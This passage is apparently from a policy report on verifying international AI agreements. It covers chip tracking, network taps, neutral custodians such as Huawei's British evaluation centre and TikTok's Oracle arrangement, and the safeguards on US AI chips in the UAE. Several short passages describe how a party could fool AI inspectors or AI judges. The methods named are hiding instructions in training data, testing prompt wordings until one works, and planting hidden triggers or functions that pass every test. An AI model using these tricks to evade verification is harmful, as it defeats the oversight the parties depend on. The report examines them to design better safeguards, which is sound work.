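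| AI inspectors | A demonstration using chip measurements |
| Sealed room with rival computers | Design only |
| The whole system | Design only |

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. The demonstration would need the gateway, one server to answer questions and another to check the work. Their simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre often carries 100 billion, so the real gateway would need specialised hardware. The demonstration would test the electronics but not the physical security. To test that, experts would still need to try to break into a full-sized site.

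### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues, mostly at the American research organisation RAND, combine network taps with five other methods. They call each method a layer because in principle it could check an entire agreement by itself. They describe in words how ready the methods are, but give no dates.

| Layer | What it can catch | What may escape | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Forbidden code, data or models | Work on chips whose protection the custodian has broken | Basic versions exist; strong ones may need new chips |
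| Network taps | Work whose traffic doesn't match the declaration | Work inside a closely linked group of chips | After more research, manufacturing and installation |
| Power and heat sensors, with re-running | Large amounts of undeclared computing | Small jobs within the margin of error | After more research, manufacturing and installation |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | A small, loyal team | Soon, with little preparation |
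| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict one another | People who lie well | Soon, with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites as well as misuse | Operations protected by good counterintelligence | Already in use |

The sensors let an outsider check a site's declared jobs against its power use. If the power use suggests a million hours of chip time and the declared jobs account for only 700,000, the custodian has to explain the other 300,000.

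The three layers that depend on people could start first. They also help protect the technical layers, because a state that wanted to sabotage the taps would need engineers to design the attack and others to install it, and any of them might reveal it. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254, but a violation may need far fewer people than the original development did. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number further as it takes over engineering work.

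The main advantage of taps and sensors is that they can work with existing chips. Replacing 4 million AI chips with secure ones at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of flexHEG for existing chips in less than two years. That now looks optimistic, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated flexHEG statements as needing research and development in April 2026. The 2024 paper also observes that inspectors can often make up for missing technology if the custodian gives them more access. They could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

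Baker and colleagues designed the layers to detect work that occupies thousands of chips for months. This suits a treaty on training but not company A's fear of theft, because a thief could run a stolen model on far fewer chips. Baker and colleagues think only the chip features and the taps might be precise enough to detect such small-scale use.

### Data centres that nobody declared

A custodian that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If the chance of being caught is 90% at a declared site and 10% at a secret one, it will build the secret one, and better taps at the declared site will make no difference.

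*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips instead of searching for hidden buildings. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record them as they leave and check later that they are still where they should be. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. The millions of chips already sold are harder to track because inspectors would first have to find them.

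Satellites can help find large sites, but a state could hide a data centre underground, under water or inside an ordinary factory. Hiding it creates other risks of discovery. For example, few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, so a foreign intelligence service would know whose employees to approach.

A state could also divide a forbidden training run among many sites, each too small to attract attention. Methods such as DiLoCo make this easier. According to the 2024 paper, sites with as few as 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Chip tracking and whistleblowers would still work, because the state would need as many chips as before and probably more staff. But if training ever became practical on thousands of ordinary home computers, tracking AI chips would no longer help.

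Hidden sites will also become more useful over time, as chips improve and developers find ways to train equally good models with less computing. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't permanently prevent a determined state from acquiring a given ability. They see its purpose as giving other states time to understand each new ability and prepare defences before it spreads.

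## Can a neutral custodian hold the asset for both sides?

Neutral custodians have partly worked, but none of the three best-known cases in computing was fully independent. In Germany, a trustee controlled access to data in a cloud that Microsoft built and ran, until Microsoft closed the service. In Britain, a centre owned by Huawei but supervised by British intelligence found serious flaws in the company's code, but was slow to confirm that Huawei's equipment ran that same code. TikTok's American arrangement relies on Oracle, which is also one of TikTok's owners. Researchers have also proposed using an AI model as the neutral party, because its memory could be erased afterwards, but they have tested this only on simple problems.

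### A German trustee for an American cloud

In 2015 many German organisations hesitated to store files with American companies, partly because American courts could order those companies to hand the files over. On 11 November Microsoft announced a German cloud service, with Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems acting as *data trustee*. Deutsche Telekom (2015) said that the service would run from two data centres in Germany and store customers' data only there. According to Microsoft, T-Systems would control both physical access to the data and permissions on the machines.

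Microsoft could access the data only if the customer or T-Systems agreed. Even then, T-Systems would supervise the work under German law, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Bringing Cloud Services to Germany Using Data Trustee Model*. If an American court demanded a German company's emails, Microsoft's engineers would have to ask T-Systems for access, and T-Systems could refuse.

T-Systems was more a keyholder than a full custodian, because Microsoft would build, pay for and operate the data centres (Directions on Microsoft, 2015). Deutsche Telekom also sold the service to its own business customers, who were paying for data protection, so it had reason to keep the service running and to guard the data.

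But Microsoft still wrote the software. A supervisor can stop a visiting engineer from opening a customer's files, but would probably not notice if a routine update contained a hidden function that copied the files elsewhere.

Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in October 2021. It said that customers' needs had changed and that the German cloud's isolation limited the flexibility and consistency it could offer. It had meanwhile opened ordinary data centres in Germany as part of its worldwide network. Deutsche Telekom's *Data protection and data stewardship in Microsoft online services* confirms that the trustee model is not available in those data centres.

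In its explanation, Microsoft did not suggest that T-Systems had failed to protect the data. Company A and state B would face the same trade-off. If a trustee cut B's copy of the model off from A's worldwide service, B's ministries would be safer from A but might wait longer for new versions.

### Britain reads Huawei's code

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied equipment for Britain's phone and internet networks. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government, to examine its products for security flaws. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes how the two sides shared control. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget. The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and GCHQ, Britain's signals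 intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers.

From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. Its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. Both sides took a risk. Huawei could put pressure on a centre it owned, and people vetted by British intelligence could find weaknesses in Huawei's code that Britain might exploit elsewhere.

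The centre also had to establish that it was reading the right code. Engineers write *source code*, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a *binary*, the file the equipment runs. Reviewing the source code is of little use if the equipment runs a binary built from different code. To rule this out, the centre had to build the binary itself and compare it with the installed one. Comparing hashes is often not enough, because two builds of the same source code can differ if, for instance, the compiler writes the date into the file. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the NCSC's aim that the centre should "routinely show equivalence" between the two.

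In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei met this standard for eight product builds and promised that, from December 2020, every official release of its network products sold in Britain would meet it. The board was satisfied with this progress. Without such a match, though, a clean review did not prove that the installed equipment was clean.

The centre had the skill to find flaws. Its 39 staff produced 30 reports in 2020, although the pandemic limited their time in its secure offices. The NCSC called their expertise world-class. In 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, which it did not blame on the Chinese state, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The following year's report discussed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest. Bad code also makes sabotage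 harder to recognise, because a deliberate flaw can look like a mistake.

But the centre could not make Huawei write better code. Huawei repaired every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020, yet the HCSEC Oversight Board saw no overall improvement in quality that year. Some repairs were slow because engineers had to visit the equipment. In 2018 the board had called long-term reliance on one old operating system unacceptable. By the end of 2020, a quarter of the affected circuit boards were still in use and awaiting replacement or an upgrade.

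The British government paid for an annual audit of the centre's independence by the accountants Ernst & Young. The auditors concluded that the safeguards had worked in 2020, but found that Huawei had been late in renewing the managing director's written authority to run the centre. Huawei had also delivered hardware late for six of the centre's nine requests, after similar delays in earlier years. The board added that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. None of this stopped the work, but an owner could obstruct an inspector in any of these ways without openly refusing to cooperate.

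American trade sanctions also made the centre less productive. The United States imposed them in May 2019 on Huawei's British company, which the centre was then part of. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a separate company that was not under sanctions. The United States had tightened its rules again in May 2020, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer vouch for some of Huawei's products. In July 2020 the British government advised network operators to stop buying them and announced that Huawei would be out of Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

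### TikTok's monitor is also an owner

In 2024 the US Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American operations or see the app banned. Officials feared that China could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. On 22 January 2026 a new joint venture took over. Silver Lake's founding announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, gives most of the terms.

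| Part of the business | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Americans' data | The joint venture, in Oracle's US cloud |
| Review of source code | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Recommendation algorithm | The joint venture retrains it on American data; ByteDance reportedly still owns it |
| Content moderation | The joint venture |
| Advertising, marketing and online shopping | US companies belonging to TikTok's global business |

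The announcement does not mention who owns the algorithm. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, cites a December memo in which TikTok's chief executive said ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee. ByteDance also kept a 19.9% stake, just below the 20% at which the law would count the venture as foreign-controlled. ByteDance has one representative on the board, who takes no part in security decisions, according to TechRepublic's *EO Brings US TikTok $14B Deal Closer to Finalizing*.

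ByteDance had earlier offered a similar plan, Project Texas, which would have stored American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine the company's code, with Oracle as a partner. Politicians were not satisfied. Fortune (2026) identifies ownership as the main difference in the new deal.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) promised that Oracle would "independently monitor" TikTok's American operations. But Oracle owns 15% of the venture, a stake worth about $2.1 billion at the reported price of $14 billion, and has one of the seven seats on its board. If Oracle reported a breach serious enough to shut the app down, it would lose much of that investment and a large cloud customer. It therefore has more reason to hide a breach than a monitor with no shares in TikTok would, though it might still report one because it could lose government contracts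 if it were caught hiding it.

The algorithm is harder to check than the data. It learns from users' behaviour which videos to show them, so reading its source code does not reveal everything it will do. In *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out that the licence might forbid the venture to remove controls required by Chinese censorship, and that a political bias might survive retraining on American data. They want the venture to publish the licence terms and let independent researchers test what the app recommends.

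Two investors in TikTok's competitors and a former employee have argued to a federal appeals court that the deal breaks the 2024 law, which forbids cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm. In their filing, Tan, Reid and Doe (2026), *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, they allege that the venture has too few engineers and depends on ByteDance's staff to maintain the app. They also allege that its data scientists are inexperienced, need help from ByteDance staff, some of them in China, to search American users' data, and often send the results back to ByteDance.

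These are one side's claims, and the court had not ruled on them by mid-November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. But the claim about engineers is plausible, because TikTok told the same court in 2024 that a new team would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it. If ByteDance's engineers still write the updates, Oracle has to find anything they might hide in each one.

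The government has relied largely on the venture's description of its safeguards. In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that federal employees could lawfully use TikTok on their work devices. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), its Office of Legal Counsel based its account of the safeguards on a letter from the venture's general counsel, and acknowledged that different facts could call the conclusion into question. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, withdrew the ban on 10 August in *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026). The general counsel's letter mentions outside audits, but a company's description of its audits is weaker evidence than the audits themselves. Britain's board, by contrast, published its auditors' findings each year, including the late deliveries.

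### Hiring a custodian for A and B

Suppose A and B hire company C to hold the weights and run the data centre. C's independence depends first on its income. If A alone paid, C would be reluctant to report A's breaches. A and B could each pay half of C's fee several years in advance, and forbid C to own shares in A or earn more when the service grows. They also need a way to replace a bad custodian. If either could dismiss C without the other's consent, C would have to please both, and might do so by reporting no breaches. An arbitrator could instead decide whether to dismiss C.

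C's own government can overrule all three. T-Systems could resist an American order because it answered to German courts, but it would have had to obey an order from those courts. Sanctions disrupted the Huawei centre even though neither Britain nor Huawei had asked for them. A and B should therefore choose a country that has little interest in the model and little reason to obey either side's government, though such a country may be hard to find.

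C also needs enough skill to notice a breach, and A and B can test this. Each could secretly plant faults in test versions of the software. If C found 12 out of 20, its detection rate for faults of that kind would be about 60%, and the parties could use that figure when they set the penalties. The rate for real sabotage might be lower, because a saboteur would choose faults that C was likely to miss.

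Updates would strain even a skilled custodian. The Huawei centre's 39 staff produced 30 reports in a year, so a team of that size would fall behind if A changed its software every week and each change needed a full report. C could approve urgent security fixes after a quick check and hold back new features until it had examined them. It should also keep the last approved version so it can revert if an update proves harmful.

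New weights are harder to check, because nobody can read them the way engineers read source code. To confirm that the weights came from the declared data and training program, C would have to repeat the training, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If A had kept detailed records, C could instead repeat a few randomly chosen steps. Otherwise, C could only test how the model behaved, and a model with a hidden function might behave well in every test.

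Hiring C also gives A another possible thief. A could give C the encrypted weights and have the key released only to protected chips, but C would have the same physical access to those chips that made B a risk. The arrangement helps A only if C has less to gain from the weights than B does, or more to lose from being caught.

### An AI model as the go-between

An AI model could also answer questions that depend on both sides' secrets and then have its memory wiped, like the AI inspectors proposed for data centres. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes this for tasks too large or complicated for cryptographic methods such as multiparty computation.

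For example, A may suspect that B has trained a model on A's answers. Checking this would require comparing B's training data with A's records, but neither side wants to show its data to the other. The two sides could load both sets into a sealed machine, where an AI model would compare them and output only "copied", "not copied" or "unclear", after which the machine would erase everything.

Shumailov and colleagues call such a machine a *trusted capable model environment*. The model must be good enough at the task and keep nothing between sessions, and both sides have to trust it. Fixed rules must limit what information goes in and out. They present this as a compromise between privacy and efficiency. A cryptographic protocol can come with a mathematical proof of what it reveals, but with this environment A and B would have to rely on the model's judgement and on the machine around it.

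They show that this approach can already solve some simple, classic problems from cryptography. In the best-known one, two millionaires want to find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Each could tell the model a figure, and the model would name the richer one. But if one of them could keep asking with different false figures, each answer would halve the range of possibilities. Twenty answers would be enough to find any fortune up to a billion dollars to the nearest thousand, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. As in a mutually private evaluation, the two sides therefore need to fix their inputs and limit the number of questions.

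A model's success on such puzzles is weak evidence that it could settle a dispute between rivals trying to mislead it. B could hide instructions in its training data, just as a custodian could hide them to deceive an AI inspector. B could also test wordings on its own copy of the model until it found one that worked. Several different models could judge the same case, but a trick that fools one may fool the others.

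Choosing a model is also awkward when A is an AI company, because B would not accept a judge that A had trained. They could agree on an open-weight model from a third developer, each test it separately and fix the version with a hash, but one side might still know about a trigger the developer had hidden in it. The longer they kept the same version, the more time each would have to study its weaknesses.

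Rivals might prefer to put the machine in a third country, because confidential computing would not reliably protect it in B's own building.

A related proposal deals with selling a secret. Suppose B's engineers discover a cheaper way to run A's model. The method is worth $10 million to A, but B could earn only $2 million from it without A. A won't pay before seeing the method, but once A has seen it, A could use it without paying. B therefore keeps quiet, and both lose a profitable deal. A non-disclosure agreement might not protect B, because B would find it hard to prove in court that A had not thought of the method independently.

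*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) suggests that each side send an AI agent into protected hardware. B's agent reveals the method, A's agent works out what it is worth, and the two negotiate a price. If they agree, the hardware releases the payment to B and the method to A. If they don't, it erases everything the agents have learned. Any price between $2 million and $10 million would leave both sides better off, and two equally strong bargainers would settle on $6 million.

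This works only if A cannot profit by breaking into the hardware. The protection is enough until the secret is so valuable that stealing it would be worth the cost and the risk of punishment. If the secret is more valuable than that, B could reveal only part of it. Stephenson and colleagues show that this is still better than revealing nothing.

The results also allow for agents that make mistakes. A can cap what its agent may spend, and B can set a minimum price. With a cap of $7 million, A would lose at most that much if B's agent talked A's agent into buying a worthless method. These results are mathematical proofs about a simplified negotiation, not tests with real companies. In practice, even if a negotiation failed, A might learn from B's offer that a cheaper method exists and is worth looking for.

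## What do the American chips in the UAE show?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) hosts some of America's most advanced AI chips, and the United States decides who there may receive more. At first, the US mainly approved chips for American companies to run. In July 2026, after the UAE had fought alongside the US against Iran, the US let the Emirati company G42 buy these chips without a licence until April 2027. The safeguards would probably reveal the theft of thousands of chips. They are weaker against barred customers who use the chips remotely, and weaker still against misuse by the Emirati state. Companies with a financial stake in the project do most of the checking, and they have published descriptions of their controls but not the results of their checks.

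### Who holds what

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, expected it to hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A preliminary agreement would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies with data centres there.

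| Right | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| To possess the site | The UAE, through G42, which owns and runs the buildings and their power and cooling |
| To own the chips | G42 for its share; American companies for most of the rest |
| To run the cloud service and the models | Microsoft in its part of G42's data centres; OpenAI, Oracle and others at Stargate UAE; G42 on its own systems |
| To use the chips | Customers whom the operator accepts, except those the terms exclude |
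| To inspect | Microsoft and G42 jointly in Microsoft's part; Chavez expected export licences to give US officials inspection rights elsewhere |
| To withdraw | Washington can stop new chips, the American operators can stop their services, and the UAE can close the site |

G42 is the custodian. The American operators are access-holders, and so is Washington, which neither owns nor uses the chips but has to authorise their supply. Where G42 runs its own chips, no American company controls the machines, and Washington depends much more on what G42 reports.

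### From Microsoft's enclave to G42's own chips

Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. American officials were worried about G42's past ties to Chinese companies such as Huawei, so the deal came with an *Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement*. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, though both governments had a say in the terms.

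Neither company had released the agreement when Chavez wrote, but some of its terms were public. The companies promise to obey US export law and prevent the diversion of Microsoft's technology. G42 checks its customers' identities and excludes Chinese customers. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter. A breach can lead to financial penalties and arbitration in London, so Microsoft would not have to rely on an Emirati court. Although the agreement did not require it, G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in various Chinese technology companies.

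In September 2024 the US government approved chips for a site that Microsoft would run. Microsoft operates its cloud in a closed-off part of G42's data centre, and the agreement appears to cover only that part. Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE.

G42 calls its own controls a "regulated technology environment". According to The National, Talal Al Kaissi, the head of G42's cloud unit, Core42, told an American conference that these controls grew out of the agreement and that the US government and Microsoft had helped shape them. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 bought hardware only from Western countries and kept the AI machines physically separate from the cooling systems and security cameras, because attackers might use those as a way in. The company screened staff, customers and visitors, and did not let Chinese nationals work in the data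 centres. Sensors recorded changes in computing load that might mean a customer was training a very large model.

Even with these measures, G42 did not immediately get the chips it wanted. In October 2025 the US government approved exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle, but not for G42. Later that year it allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

In February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a further, voluntary assurance framework. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a House committee that the framework would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users, as Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. Helberg said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using G42's chips improperly. In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first shipments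 of Nvidia chips had arrived.

### The terms of July 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sorts countries into groups that affect which goods they can receive without a licence. The UAE had been in two groups that face extra restrictions because of concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. On 10 July 2026, BIS moved it to group A:5, which includes many of America's closest partners (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

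AI chips for the UAE still need a US export licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. Press reports described military goods, satellites and advanced chips as now licence-free for the UAE. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the new US rule instead widens access to licence exceptions, which have their own conditions.

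| Recipient in the UAE | Terms for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence and no end date; state-owned companies and contractors do not qualify |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence and no end date |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | A licence, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
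| Any other company | A licence, unless BIS agrees to add the company to the list |

The entries for G42 and Core42 set no maximum number of chips and list no security conditions. Al Kaissi says G42 will keep its existing controls anyway.

According to the explanatory part of the rule, G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. BIS does not explain whether this means registering in an American state, moving the headquarters or selling a majority of the shares. The binding text does not mention becoming American, and it makes the permission expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the companies apply, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

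American export lawyers told the business news service EnterpriseAM in November that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how seriously to take it. Emirati officials had earlier indicated that G42 would become mostly American-owned, and Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. In November G42 said only that it already had substantial American ties and was keeping its options under review. June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the company.

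Becoming an American company would hurt G42's business because it sells "sovereign AI", meaning computing that a foreign customer can use without coming under American law. US investigators with a warrant can obtain data that American companies hold abroad, and fear of such access led Microsoft to hire a German trustee. If G42 were American, it would find it much harder to promise its customers protection from these warrants.

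### What can Washington take back?

The permission covers deliveries, so its expiry would stop new shipments but leave the installed chips running. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips remain useful for the most advanced work for roughly three to four years. The threat of expiry is therefore strongest against a host that still has empty racks. The fixed date also gives G42 a reason to get as many chips as it can before April.

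The UAE would struggle to replace American supplies. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's latest chips for training, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals. American companies also supply much of the software. If they withdrew their services, G42 could still run open-weight models on its own chips but would lose access to OpenAI's best models.

When Washington licensed each shipment, it could impose a mild penalty by delaying one order over a missing record. Saudi Arabia still faces limited penalties of this kind, because the United States can revoke its licence for a particular product or user, according to Park. Since July, Washington's main available sanction against G42 has been to remove it from the list or let its permission lapse, and the threat of such a heavy penalty is less believable for a small breach.

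Chavez warns of a gradual loss of control that he calls drift. For example, an operator with 100,000 licensed chips might add a few thousand more, then more cooling, then another building. Each step looks minor and appears to follow the rules, but eventually the site is far larger than anything American officials assessed. The July rule makes drift easier because new deliveries to G42 no longer need a licence application, which might prompt a fresh review.

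The UAE also has leverage over the United States. It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion there, and Emirati money has gone into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and would lose if G42 could no longer buy chips. Chavez fears that this dependence could reverse the leverage, because American companies and officials might adjust their policies to keep Gulf money.

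### Which breaches would the checks reveal?

The known safeguards divide the work among several parties.

| Safeguard | Who checks | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic tracking, as planned | G42, with a view for US officials | Chips that have left their site | Barred customers working over the network |
| Customer checks | G42 or the American operator | A barred company using its own name | A front company |
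| Sensors on computing load | G42 | An unusually large training run | Smaller jobs, or readings that G42 alters |
| Joint compliance committee | Microsoft and G42 | Breaches in Microsoft's part | Work on G42's own systems |
| Export control officer in the UAE | BIS, with Emirati authorities | Smuggling through traders and ports | What installed chips are computing |

*Diverted chips* are the easiest breach to find. Suppose G42 has 100,000 chips, and an American inspector may choose any 300 and confirm that each is in its rack. The inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap if 1,000 chips have disappeared (1 − 0.99^300), but only a 26% chance if 100 have. Tracking could do better because every chip could report regularly and automatically, provided nobody had extracted the keys that identify the chips.

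*Remote use* by a Chinese company does not require moving any chips, and until recently it did not necessarily break American export rules. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. The ban on Chinese customers in the UAE therefore depended largely on company agreements and on conditions attached to particular licences.

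The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to a large amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sites linked into one system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work among them.

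The rule also covers chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner or operator needs permission if it later starts providing the restricted access. Data centres already providing it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. G42's place on the July list does not exempt it, because that list does not override the part of the regulations that contains the new rule.

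Exporters now have to obtain information about a data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre does not supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This gives the data centre a reason to answer. But the exporter still sees only the customer list the data centre provides, and a front company may look respectable on it.

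The limit is also high enough for a barred customer to run a stolen model, though not to train a leading one. It amounts to less than 1% of the chips planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE, and those chips are more powerful than H100s. There is also some doubt whether BIS has the legal power to regulate remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously supported a bill to grant it this power, which suggests that BIS thought it needed the legislation.

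*Misuse by the host* is the hardest breach to detect. The published safeguards mostly concern China. The July rule lets the Emirati defence ministry receive chips without a licence, and the approved list does not require it to report what it runs on them. If a ministry used OpenAI's service for forbidden surveillance, OpenAI might notice from the requests. If the ministry ran an open-weight model on G42's own chips, G42's sensors might record the work, but the government's national security adviser controls G42.

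Model developers fear that someone will copy their weights, but the US government does little to help them prevent it. The government had never enforced its control on exporting model weights, and the November rule formally abolished it. Protection therefore depends on each developer's security and contracts. Microsoft had considered what it called a "vault within a vault", which would isolate both chips and weights inside G42's building, but Chavez does not report that Microsoft built one.

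Microsoft's position resembles Oracle's at TikTok. It is an investor in G42 and one of its suppliers, and it sits on the committee that is supposed to find G42's breaches. It has a strong reason to protect its own technology, but less reason to publicise a failure. Chavez also found that no American body was responsible for monitoring how customers used exported AI systems across all these sites.

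The public has little evidence on whether the checks work. Helberg told Congress that when Washington raised concerns about transactions involving China, the UAE had "worked to address those concerns". This suggests that someone was monitoring transactions and that the UAE responded, but Combs's report of the testimony gives no numbers or examples. An annual report on the UAE, like that of Britain's Huawei board, could give the numbers of chips inspected, customers refused and alarms investigated.

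### Reliable conduct or wartime help?

BIS justified relaxing the terms by calling the UAE a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and citing the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

The sequence of events suggests that the war mattered more to the timing. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes years of Emirati lobbying for chips. After the war began, Emirati officials went directly to the White House and found it more receptive. By then the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. An American official said the decision to fight had shown that the UAE was a reliable ally.

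Conduct had played some part before that. G42 had cut its ties with Huawei, and Washington had been widening G42's access since 2024, first at Microsoft's site and later through G42's own purchases. But the ambassador announced the first Nvidia shipments only about two months before the July rule. Neither government has published an audit from those months that would justify dropping the licence requirement. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected in July that help against Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure.

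Supporters reply that if Washington is slow or strict, Gulf states may turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, and the United States would then have no say over their data centres. Chavez, who wants much stronger oversight, accepts this argument and considers some leakage a risk that any overseas project has to manage. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, called the July change one of the administration's most significant achievements.

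This is a good argument for supplying chips under conditions, but a weaker one for removing them. The UAE had already accepted American terms and had few other places to buy comparable chips. Washington could have rewarded the UAE with faster licences or a larger quota while still reviewing each large delivery.

Critics also object to the Trump family's business ties with Sheikh Tahnoon. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. MGX, which BIS promised to treat favourably, used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Kessler told Congress that he had not discussed the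 UAE's chips with the family or World Liberty's executives.

None of this proves that the payments influenced the rule, and the war alone is enough to explain it. The payments still weaken the arrangement, because they give outsiders less reason to believe that the US government would punish a breach by a business partner of the president's family.

Rewarding an ally with chips also changes what the ally expects. If access depends on military help, the UAE may reasonably expect Washington to overlook a minor breach while the US needs Emirati bases and pilots. The UAE also has to worry that it could follow every rule and still lose its chips in a quarrel over oil or Iran.

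### When the data centre is a target

In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck the Bahrain site because of the site's role in providing intelligence to the US military. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a purported map of its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

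The safeguards against theft and misuse would not have helped, because encryption does not protect a disk from fire and a court in London cannot stop a missile. The custodian had also become a target partly because of whose machines it was hosting.

The damage was uneven. An attack on one data centre need not destroy a model, because its developer can keep another copy of the weights at home, but customers' records may have no second copy. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones, which are separate groups of data centres within a region. The lost computing capacity is also hard to replace quickly, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted that month.

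By then, six people familiar with the project told Reuters, the UAE was revising its plans. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Two people expected construction of the first phase, near the air base, to continue with some added protection. Officials were considering underground halls, missile interceptors, electronic jamming and, for military data, sites inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision.

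Spreading the chips across more sites would make them harder to destroy but also harder to inspect. Ten sites need ten guarded perimeters, and moving chips between them gives smugglers more opportunities. The US government would have to negotiate access to each new site, and it would have had more leverage while every delivery still needed a licence.

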